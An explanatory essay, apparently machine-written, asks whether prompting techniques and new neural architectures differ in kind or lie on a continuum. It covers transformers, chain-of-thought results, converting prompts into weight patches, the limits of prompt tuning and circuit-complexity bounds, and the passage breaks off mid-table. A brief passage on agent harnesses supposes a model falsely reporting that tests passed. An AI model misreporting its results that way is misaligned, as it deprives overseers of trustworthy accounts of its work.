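# Prompting Techniques and New Architectures in AI: Sharp Boundary or Continuum

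## What prompts, weights, architectures and harnesses are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. People have found two ways to get better results from these models. Prompting techniques change only the text that goes into the model; the best-known example is asking it to work through a problem step by step. Architectural changes alter the network itself. The most important one came in 2017, when researchers at Google proposed the transformer to replace the recurrent networks then standard for language. Most language models since have been transformers.

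Anyone with a keyboard can try a new prompt in a minute, while a new architecture usually means training a network from scratch. But a good deal of later work fits neither description well, such as prompts that a training algorithm produces, models that reason step by step without being asked, networks that run the same layers several times, and software that sends a model one prompt after another until a task is finished. So it isn't obvious whether prompting and architecture are two kinds of thing or two ends of a scale, and the answer affects how to forecast AI progress.

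### How a language model produces text

Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers). Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German, and vectors of 512 numbers. They also added to each vector a pattern of numbers that encodes the token's position, because the network would otherwise have no information about word order.

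The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. From every vector the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the matches into proportions that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ the length of a key, the whole step is

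$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where softmax is the function that turns matches into proportions. When a transformer generates text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, never on words still to come. After attention, a feed-forward network (two matrix multiplications, with a step in between that sets negative numbers to zero) processes each position separately. Past the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

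One such run, from input to probabilities, is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* describes this as "tacking each output back onto the input". An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes, each through the same number of layers whether the next token is easy or hard to predict. In short, written-out reasoning can help because each written step becomes input to the passes that follow.

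The weights are the numbers in the network's matrices. They start out random. During training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm compares the predictions with the actual text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The largest models have more than a trillion weights, according to Quanta Magazine. The weights normally stay fixed after training.

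### Four places to change a system

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, wrote prompting as a conditional probability:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\theta(Y \mid [P; X])$$

Here $X$ is the user's input, $P$ is extra text placed before it, $Y$ is the output and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Changing $P$ is prompting. Changing $\theta$ means further training, called fine-tuning. Changing the architecture means replacing the function that $\Pr$ stands for, the fixed plan of which operations happen in what order. The weights can rarely be kept unchanged after that, because each one is an entry in a matrix defined by the old architecture.

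The fourth place, the harness, falls outside the formula. It is the software that determines what to send as $[P; X]$, how many times to call the model, and what to do with $Y$. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the equation "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts everything except the model as the harness. The phrase "harness engineering" came into use only in February 2026. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, takes an example from the documentation of a commercial product: "Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it".

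Older lists of techniques fit the four places fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* sorts improvements made after the main training run into five categories, none of which changes the architecture. Prompting belongs to the prompt, and better data for fine-tuning belongs to the weights. Scaffolding (programs that structure a model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it) and solution choice (generating several candidate answers and selecting one) belong mostly to the harness. Tool use belongs to both the harness, which has to run the tool, and the weights, because developers often train the model to call it.

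### A clear case of prompting: chain of thought in 2022

By 2022 the usual way to prompt a model was to put a few solved examples before the question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made one change, which *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes as turning each example from a pair (input, output) into a triple (input, chain of thought, output). In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary version gave only the answer, 11. The new version first showed that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The next question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary example, but after the new one it wrote out the subtraction and addition and got 9.

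The team wrote eight worked examples by hand and used them for four sets of math word problems. A fifth set, which was multiple-choice, had four examples of its own. The team tested five families of models without fine-tuning any of them. On GSM8K, the benchmark where models scored lowest without the technique, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Model | Ordinary examples | With chain of thought |
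|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 420 million weights | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| UL2, 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex, size not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The best earlier result, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 that its developers had fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a verifier. Eight examples in a prompt did slightly better than this dedicated training, at least on the largest models. With the same examples, the smallest models produced fluent but illogical steps and gave worse answers. This matters for classifying the technique because it changes only the prompt, yet whether it helped, and by how much, depended on the model's weights. The effect also depended on the task, since worked examples did not help on single-step problems,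 which PaLM 540B already got right 94.1% of the time.

Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the method raised the score, using LaMDA 137B. A row of dots before the answer left the score at 6.4%, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%, which counts against the idea that the examples merely help the model use relevant knowledge. Asking for just the equation gave 5.4%. Only reasoning in words, placed before the answer, raised the score, to 14.3%. Worked examples written by two other members of the team gave 15.5% and 17.6%, so the exact wording was not critical on arithmetic. It mattered more on a toy task about tracking coin flips, where scores ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who had written the examples.

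Researchers soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce the same behavior without any examples. The 2022 scores are now out of date, but the experiment is still about as pure a case of prompting as there is, because only the text changed while the weights, architecture and software stayed the same.

### A clear case of architecture: from recurrent networks to the transformer

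A recurrent network processes a sentence one token after another while carrying along a hidden state, a vector that serves as a running summary. The state at position $t$ is a function of the token there and of the previous state:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was the leading version. It adds gates that control what the running state keeps and what it drops. As *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) states, no recurrent network can compute the state at one position until it has computed the states at every earlier position. This limitation leaves a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once idle much of the time.

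The transformer has no such chain. Vaswani and colleagues compared the two designs for a text of $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$. A recurrent layer needs a number of consecutive operations proportional to $n$, while an attention layer needs a constant number. In a recurrent layer, information from the first token must pass through every state in between to reach the last, while attention connects the two tokens directly. The total work grows as $n^2 d$ in an attention layer and as $n d^2$ in a recurrent layer. By this count, with vectors of 512 numbers, an attention layer does about a tenth as much work as a recurrent layer on a sentence of 50 tokens, but about ten times as much on a document of 5,000 tokens.

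This trade-off worked well for the sentences in the original translation tests, where the new network beat the best earlier systems with less training computation. The added parallelism helps mainly during training, when the whole text is available from the start. In ordinary use, a transformer still produces one token at a time.

An LSTM processes its input in sequence, whatever that input contains. Neither a prompt nor a change to its weights can make it compute all positions at once, because its architecture sets the order of operations.

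### Hard cases

Some techniques fall between these two ends. One is the learned or "soft" prompt, which enters the network where a prompt does but is made by training, like a small set of weights. Lester and colleagues put extra vectors in front of the user's input, where the vectors of a written prompt would go, and trained them with the same kind of algorithm that trains weights, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. The trained vectors need not match any word, and the team mostly could not interpret them. Five such vectors contain 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion weights in the largest model they used. With prompts of 100 vectors, that model did as well on a set of eight language tasks as it did when they retrained all of its weights. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) still uses the method, combining it with reinforcement learning, where training rewards outputs that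 pass a check, and again keeps the model's own weights fixed.

Reasoning models are hard to classify for a different reason. Their developers train them to produce a long chain of thought without being asked. The output looks much like what PaLM produced in response to the 2022 prompts, and the architecture can be the same, but a change to the weights causes it instead of a prompt. Reasoning models would therefore be grouped with chain-of-thought prompting if techniques were sorted by what the model does, but not if they were sorted by what the developers changed.

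A looped transformer has a changed architecture, since it applies one block of layers several times before it outputs anything. But the repeated passes were directly motivated by a prompting technique, chain of thought, according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026). The intermediate steps stay in the hidden states instead of becoming text. The depth of the computation and the number of weights ordinarily grow together, but looping adds depth without adding weights, as *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) points out. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which a shallow looped network nearly matched an unlooped one of the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Several groups have released looped language models with 1 to 3.5 billion weights, which is small by current standards.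 A related method, Coconut, feeds the model's hidden state back in as its next input, where an ordinary model would feed back a token. It leaves the layers unchanged and alters only what passes from one run to the next.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines an agent harness as a system for managing context, meant to supply at every step "everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading". By that definition, a harness looks like an automatic prompt writer, because only text (or images turned into vectors) ever reaches the model. Macedo's definition is stricter. It requires a harness to run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model tools that affect an outside environment; manage its context; and include at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions, such as a program that checks whether the tests really passed.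 The last requirement is the strongest reason to distinguish harnesses from prompts, because an instruction not to report false success works only if the model follows it.

### Three questions in one

"Sharp boundary or continuum?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether there is an exact point at which a change stops being prompting. The second is whether intermediate cases exist. The third is whether clear cases of prompting and clear cases of new architectures differ in kind, meaning that one has a property that no amount of the other would supply.

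An exact cutoff does not establish a difference in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* mentions the body mass index, on which a value above 30 counts as obese. People just above and just below that line are nearly the same weight for their height. Two things can also differ clearly when there are intermediate cases between them. Twilight lies between day and night, and nobody can name the minute when it begins, but noon and midnight are easy to tell apart.

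Philosophers call the underlying problem the sorites puzzle, from the Greek for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. The argument starts from the premises that one grain of wheat does not make a heap and that adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. It follows that a million grains do not make a heap either. The same reasoning, run backwards from a million grains, makes a single grain a heap. Most theorists conclude that the argument has a flaw, though they disagree about where. Some hold that a sharp line exists but nobody can know its location, while others hold that for some numbers of grains there is no fact of the matter. Theorists on both sides accept that heaps exist. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* uses the name "line-drawing fallacy" for the everyday version, the argument that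 X and Y are not really different because no definite line separates them.

The same argument, applied to language models, leads to the false conclusion that training all 11 billion of a model's parameters is not retraining it. The argument assumes that training one parameter is not retraining the model, and that training one more never changes this. The conclusion is false even though no exact number between 20,480 and 11 billion marks where retraining begins.

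Some hard cases do not lie along a scale like this, though. Another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. Measuring more finely would not help, because the word developed to describe people with one head, for whom removing a head and making someone headless are the same thing. Soft prompts are similar. Until they appeared, anything placed before the user's input was also something a person could write without training anything, and the word "prompt" covered both features.

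One can always settle such a case by choosing a definition, and people do. Macedo gives a yes-or-no test by which a program that calls a model once and stops is not an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the same single call as a "degenerate special case" of an agent, which makes it the lowest point on a scale. Both definitions are consistent, and choosing between them doesn't change how the program behaves. But a definition can't settle the question about kind, because the answer depends on facts about what systems can compute, what training they need and what they cost.

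## Whether a prompt can be replaced by a change to the weights

The most obvious difference between training and prompting is that only training changes a model's weights. This distinction is exact for the stored files, since one copy of a model can serve a million users with a million different prompts. If every prompt could be replaced by a change to the weights that produced the same behavior, the distinction would be about how an adjustment is stored, with little bearing on what the adjustment can do. Researchers have tried converting prompts into weight changes and weight changes into prompts, and have also looked for adjustments that are hard to convert.

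### A prompt as a patch to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out the conversion from prompt to weights for a single transformer layer, also called a block. Earlier text can affect the current token there only through attention. Let $a$ be the attention output at that token when nothing comes before it, and $a_C$ the output when a context does. The feed-forward network starts by multiplying whatever it receives by a weight matrix $W$. A change $\Delta W$ therefore replaces the context if

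$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$$

Many matrices satisfy this. As long as $a$ is not zero, the smallest of them (the one whose squared entries have the lowest sum) is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^T}{\|a\|^2}$$

This matrix has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of $a^T$. It has no effect on any input at right angles to $a$.

A small case shows how it works. Let $W$ have 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the attention output be $(1, 0)$ without the context and $(1, 1)$ with it. The context has added $(0, 1)$, which $W$ turns into $(0, 2)$. Multiplying by $a^T = (1, 0)$ and dividing by its squared length, 1, gives

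$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original matrix applied to $(1, 1)$ and the patched matrix applied to $(1, 0)$ both give $(1, 2)$, so the rest of the feed-forward network receives the same numbers.

Real transformer blocks also add their input back to their output, so the team had to change a bias vector (a list of numbers the network adds at the end) as well as the matrix. They checked the full version on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where using the prompt and changing the weights gave results that agreed to within about a millionth.

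The result is close to plain algebra, because when a matrix multiplies a vector, changing the matrix can always produce the same output as changing the vector. The formula holds for any prompt, including a meaningless one, and for a network whose weights are still random, so it doesn't explain how models learn from examples in a prompt. Models also don't compute this weight change when they process a prompt. The result does show that, for one token in one forward pass, a change to the weights could reproduce any effect that context has on a block's output.

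Dherin and colleagues did find some signs of a closer link with learning. When they fine-tuned a model on the same examples they had put in its context, the error fell in a similar way, and the changes to the weights pointed in similar directions. They also swapped the attention layer for a recurrent one of about the same size. The formula still gave a patch, but the patches no longer settled down as the context grew longer, so a patch's behavior depends on the architecture.

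### Why one patch is not enough

The patch depends on $a$, which is different for every token. Suppose a second token has the attention output $(0, 1)$ without the context and $(1, 1)$ with it. The correct result is again $(1, 2)$, but the patched matrix gives $(0, 2)$, the same as the original matrix. Adding a 1 in the top right corner gives a matrix that works for both tokens, but that matrix also determines the result for every other token. A third token, with the attention output $(1, 1)$ with or without the context, should give $(1, 2)$ and now gives $(2, 4)$. With two dimensions and three tokens, there are too many conditions for one matrix to meet. Dherin and colleagues conclude that for transformers in general, no single fixed change to the weights reproduces a context exactly.

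Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, tested the equivalence on language models that people use. Models such as Google's Gemma have no bias vector to patch, so the team made rank-1 changes to two feed-forward matrices and also changed a vector that scales the block's output. They asked the billion-weight version of Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They gave a second copy patches instead of the prompt, and recomputed the patches for each token so that they included the effect of both the request and the words written so far.

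When each number was stored in 32 bits, both copies chose the same token at every step. In a 16-bit format closer to everyday use, agreement fell to 87.5% because the patch involves dividing by numbers near zero. A more stable version of the patch restored it to 100%. The method also worked with an image in the context, on the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3, and on a different model, Falcon. It would fail on a block that forces its output to a fixed length with no adjustable scale, though the team knows of no real model built that way.

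This method still requires a prompt, because the algorithm runs the model with the prompt, records each layer's output, and computes patches that reproduce those outputs. A patch can replace the prompt permanently only if it stays the same from token to token.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for the best compromise. They ran a model on a set of example inputs with and without an instruction and recorded how far the instruction moved the attention output each time. The average of these movements gave them a fixed vector to add. For the fixed matrix they minimized the total squared error over all the examples, which has the solution

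$$\Delta W = \Big(\sum_i W\delta_i a_i^T\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the movement for example $i$. For the three tokens above, which should all give $(1, 2)$, this matrix gives $(0.67, 1.33)$ twice and $(1.33, 2.67)$ once. It spreads the error around instead of leaving it all on one token.

The team applied the method layer by layer to the smaller Gemma 3 model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

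| Task | With the prompt | With a fixed patch and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply a list of numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up an invented dictionary of 4 entries | 100 | 100 |
| Look up an invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

Ten examples were enough for arithmetic. When rewriting abusive comments politely, the patched model left about as little toxicity as the prompted one (6.2% against 6.7%), but its versions were less faithful to reference rewrites. Accuracy on the invented dictionaries dropped sharply when the question was worded differently from those used to compute the patch. A fixed patch therefore reproduces the effect of a simple instruction well, but does worse when the right response varies a lot between inputs.

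*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) shows much the same split with a different method. AI systems, including Gemini 4 Argon, wrote small changes directly into a model's weights. The unedited model solved 40.8% of a set of problems with numerical answers, and 59.0% when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The edited model solved 59.1% without the phrase, and adding it made no real difference (58.4%). Putting sixteen worked solutions in the prompt still did better than any of these, at 67.4%. In two of the four runs, the edit was a rank-1 change to a feed-forward matrix, the same kind of change as in Dherin and colleagues' formula.

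### From weights back to prompts

There is much less evidence for the opposite conversion, from a weight change to a prompt. In *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2026) converted a change to one weight matrix into what they call "steering prompts". They multiplied the weight change by the layer's inputs on a set of example texts and averaged the results into a single vector. They then restored the original weights and added the vector to the layer's output at every position. They evaluated RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on a test of identifying people's professions from short biographies. The original model scored 64.5%, and the model with changed weights scored 71.9%. With the vector added, the original model scored between 71.8% and 72.0%, depending on how many example texts were used to compute the average.

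That result covers only one task, one matrix and one small model. The vector belongs with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to shift its behavior. It isn't an ordinary prompt, because nobody could type it and it enters in the middle of the network. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) describes how to turn steering vectors into lasting rank-1 weight changes, so there are now results in both directions, from weights to vectors and from vectors to weights. There is no comparable result for text, and no one has shown that an arbitrary change to the weights has an equivalent in words.

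### From text prompts to full fine-tuning

Several common methods lie between writing a prompt and retraining a model. The table orders them by how directly they change the way the model processes its input.

| Method | What someone adjusts | Needs training? | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Words before the input | No | No |
| Soft prompt | Vectors at the input, in place of words | Yes | No |
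| Prefix-tuning | Vectors at every attention layer | Yes | No |
| Low-rank adapter | A small addition to some weight matrices | Yes | Yes, within a narrow range |
| Context distillation | Weights, until the model behaves as if prompted | Yes | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Yes | Yes |

A soft prompt can do everything a text prompt can, because it can use the vectors for real words. Prefix-tuning can do everything a soft prompt can. In a model where each position sees only earlier ones, a soft prompt's hidden states at every layer don't depend on what the user types next, so prefix-tuning can set them directly.

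A low-rank adapter, usually known as LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and $B$ and $A$ share an inner dimension of 4, training adjusts 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Full fine-tuning could make any change to $W$ that training $B$ and $A$ can, and many more.

Context distillation gets its name from its goal, so it can use an adapter or retrain every weight. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, define it as making a model without the prompt match the outputs of the original model with it. In the notation of the previous section, training looks for new weights $\theta'$ that minimize the distance between

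$$\Pr\nolimits_\theta(Y \mid [P; X]) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr\nolimits_{\theta'}(Y \mid X)$$

over many inputs $X$. Developers have a practical reason to do this, since a long prompt costs computation every time and takes up room in the model's input. The drawback is that each purpose needs its own set of changed weights. Cai and colleagues also describe the reverse, expressing a change to the weights as a prompt, and think it preferable when people want to read, control or extend what the model has been told.

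The proposed dividing line combines two tests. The first is whether anything needs training, which separates text prompts from soft prompts. The second is whether the weights change, which separates prefix-tuning from adapters. From text prompts through prefix-tuning, each method includes the one before it as a special case. Adapters don't include prefix-tuning, because a fixed change to the weights can't in general reproduce the effect of a context exactly. If prefix-tuning doesn't include adapters either, the two differ in more than degree.

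### Two examples that no prompt can teach

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that a prompt cannot always make a transformer produce the correct outputs. For a transformer with a single layer, they constructed a dataset of two examples, each two tokens long. The last token is the same in both, but the correct output for it differs. No prompt of any length makes the network get both right, even if the prompt consists of freely chosen vectors.

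The reason is how attention combines a prompt with an input. At the shared last token, the attention output is a weighted average of a contribution from the input and a contribution from the prompt. Because the last token is the same in both examples, the prompt's contribution points in the same direction both times, and only its share of the average can vary. In a two-dimensional picture, the first input pulls the output to the right and the correct answer lies straight up, so the prompt has to pull up and to the left. The second input pulls to the left and the correct answer lies straight down, so the prompt has to pull down and to the right. The prompt's direction is fixed, so one prompt can't do both. Changing the feed-forward weights solves the problem, because the feed-forward network receives a different attention output in each example and can learn to map each one to any result.

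The team confirmed this with vectors of ten numbers. Lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point did not reduce the error further, while fine-tuning and a low-rank adapter of width 2 both brought it almost to zero.

The proof assumes a single layer, attention matrices of full rank, and vectors long enough for the construction to work. It also concerns exact memorization of a dataset designed to make that impossible. The paper proves a weaker theorem for deeper networks. If no layer magnifies differences between its inputs too much, and the prompt's vectors stay within a size limit, the network always gives different inputs different outputs, so no such prompt can teach a task in which two inputs must share an output.

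However, another theorem in the same paper shows that, for any desired accuracy, it is possible to construct a single transformer that can approximate any function in a very broad class when given a suitable prompt. The network in effect contains a catalog of functions, and the prompt selects one. The limits of prompting therefore depend on the network's weights rather than on prompting itself, and the gap between what prompts and weight changes can achieve is specific to a given network.

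### Coins that a prompt can and cannot describe

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, connect that gap to what a model learned during its original training. They trained a small transformer and a small LSTM to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a new coin, whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best prediction for the next one is then

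$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

and networks trained in this way come close to it. The question was whether a prompt could adapt them to a narrower task.

The first task used a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors made both networks predict as well as possible. None of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips did, probably because the formula gives a prediction of 12.5% after six flips with no heads and 25% after six flips with one head, neither of which is 20%. A much longer sequence of real flips would in theory match the soft prompt.

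For the second task, half of the sequences came from the 20% coin and half from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Retraining all the weights reached the best possible score, and so did a low-rank adapter on the transformer. No kind of prompt did, and lengthening the prompt from 6 vectors to 25 didn't help. After ten heads in a row, the right prediction for this task is 80%, because the coin is almost certainly the 80% one, but the formula above gives 11/12, or about 92%. To correct this, a prompt would have to make the network predict as if only two coins were possible. No sequence of flips can do that if the network started out treating every bias as possible, because the flips are evidence about one coin, and more of them narrow the estimate to a single value.

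This explanation assumes an ideal predictor that has fully absorbed its training data, and it covers only prompts made of real tokens. For soft prompts, the evidence for the limit is experimental and comes from two small networks. In one exception, the team trained a soft prompt for an untrained transformer with random weights. The transformer came fairly close to the best score on the two-coin task, though its predictions soon got worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used to train the prompt. This suggests that the limit comes partly from what the trained networks had already learned.

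It is hard to say how much of this applies to large language models. The coin networks took only heads and tails as input, whereas a person can tell a language model that a coin is one of two kinds. Genewein and colleagues predict that a prompt will still fall short on tasks that require behavior unlike anything in the training data, but they accept that those tasks are hard to identify for the largest models.

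### Whether a prefix can change where a model looks

A third proposed limit is in dispute. In 2023 Petrov and colleagues argued that a prefix can't change how a layer divides its attention among the words of the input, only add something to the result. Suppose that in a single layer, a token gives 70% of its attention to one word and 30% to another. If a prefix then takes half of all the attention, the two words are left with 35% and 15%, the same ratio as before. An adapter that changes the query and key matrices can alter that ratio directly.

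Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, accept this for shallow networks but argue that it explains little about deep ones. Whatever a prefix adds in the first layer becomes part of the input to the second, where it can change the queries and keys. In large language models, they found that prefixes shift attention patterns considerably, and longer prefixes shift them more, yet the models still perform badly. With one training example per category, LLaMA2-7B scored 21.3% on a set of BigBench questions after prefix-tuning and 67.4% with a low-rank adapter. Qwen2.5-3B scored 52.0% and 61.4% respectively.

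They blame competition for attention instead. A prefix and an input share a fixed total of attention, so when one is much longer, it leaves little for the other. If every position drew equal attention, a prefix of 32 vectors would get half of the total next to an input of 32 tokens, and about 1% next to one of 3,200.

Neither side's accuracy figures show what a prefix could do under ideal training. Full fine-tuning can represent anything a low-rank adapter can, yet it scored only 38.8% in the same test on LLaMA2-7B, presumably because there were too few examples to train billions of weights well. The remedy that Wang, Chen and colleagues chose is stronger evidence. They removed the prefix from the attention calculation and used a trained matrix instead, which acts on every token and doesn't compete with the input. Scores on the BigBench questions rose to 71.2% for LLaMA2-7B and 76.6% for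 Qwen2.5-3B. The new method grew out of a prompting method, but it is a small change of architecture because it adds new weights and a new operation to the network.

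## How writing out steps changes what a transformer can compute

Another proposed distinction is that a prompt can get better work out of a network, but only a new architecture can lift a fundamental limit on what it can compute. Chain of thought is the natural test of this view, and people disagree about what it shows. In an online debate about AI progress, one writer argued that a transformer provably can't carry out certain computations when it has to answer immediately, and that chain of thought eases this limit enough to count as a half-step toward a more general architecture. Another replied that chain of thought lifts no fundamental constraint and only makes better use of the model's existing weights.

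Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time, memory or hardware they require, has theorems that bear on both claims.

### Circuit depth and the class TC0

In this theory, a circuit is a set of simple gates joined by one-way wires. Each gate computes one bit from the bits it receives, and the last gate's bit is the yes-or-no answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Gates on the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the answer takes with unlimited hardware.

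Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define TC0 as the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using gates with any number of inputs, including MAJORITY gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Each input length has its own circuit. The number of gates can grow as a fixed power of the input length, but the depth must stay the same. Without MAJORITY gates, the class is AC0, which is provably smaller because no AC0 circuit family can tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

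A transformer fits this description because its number of layers doesn't grow with its input. Each layer mostly adds, multiplies and averages, and circuits with MAJORITY gates can do all of this in a constant number of levels. A fixed stack of layers therefore amounts to a circuit of fixed depth, so a transformer that answers in a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0, whatever its weights. This assumes that the number of bits in each stored number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the limit tightens to AC0 if the number of bits stays constant.

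Multiplying two long numbers and adding up a long list of them are both in TC0, so the TC0 limit doesn't explain why a model fails at multiplication. The first writer in the online debate used arithmetic as the example of something a transformer can't do in one pass. A better example is a task where each step depends on the result of the one before and nobody knows a shortcut.

### Five cups and eight swaps

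Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone makes eight swaps, each exchanging the cups in two positions. Where does cup A end up?

| Swap | Positions exchanged | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | E C A B D |
| 5 | 3 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | E B D C A |
| 7 | 1 and 3 | D B E C A |
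| 8 | 4 and 5 | D B E A C |

A transformer that must answer in one pass receives only the middle column. It can't apply the fourth swap to the order left by the third because it hasn't worked out that order yet, but it could combine the swaps in pairs. Together, the first two swaps move the cup in position 1 to position 3, the cup in 3 to 2, and the cup in 2 to 1, whichever cups are there. One level of work turns eight swaps into four combined moves, a second turns those into two, and a third leaves one, which sends A to position 4.

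This method takes three levels for eight swaps, ten for 1,024 and twenty for about a million. A network with a few dozen layers could therefore handle eight swaps in principle, but its number of layers is fixed, and longer lists need more levels. A constant-depth method exists for four cups, but nobody has found one for five. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. A constant-depth solution would therefore mean that TC0 and NC1 are the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

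A transformer that writes the right-hand column as it goes needs no such method. It produces each new order by looking up the last one it wrote and the next swap on the list, then exchanging two letters. Eight orders of five letters make 40 tokens, each from its own forward pass, and the last order is the answer. Each pass would do the same amount of serial work for the eight-thousandth swap as for the eighth.

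### How many steps it takes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. If it writes $t(n)$ tokens for an input of $n$ tokens, then

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve this way. The left side means that whatever a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) can do in $t$ steps, some transformer can do by writing about $t$ tokens. The right side means that whatever the transformer does, a Turing machine can do in roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps. The tilde means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors.

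To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer uses each token to record the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved along the tape. Adding up the moves gives the machine's current position. Attention then finds the last time the machine was there and retrieves the symbol it left. The transformer doesn't need a separate memory, because the text it has written contains the whole history.

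Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits, using one written token for each gate. Take a circuit that flips its first input and then applies AND to the result and the second input. With inputs 0 and 1, the transformer writes 1 for the NOT gate, reads that 1 and the second input, and writes 1 for the AND gate. Even if a result took several levels to compute, the next pass can read it as an input once it is written, and use all its layers on the next gate. Li and colleagues say this also explains why a row of dots didn't help in the 2022 experiment on chain of thought, since dots add forward passes but don't carry any intermediate results.

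The table shows what different amounts of writing allow. The middle column ignores constant factors.

| Tokens written | For a 1,000-token input | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
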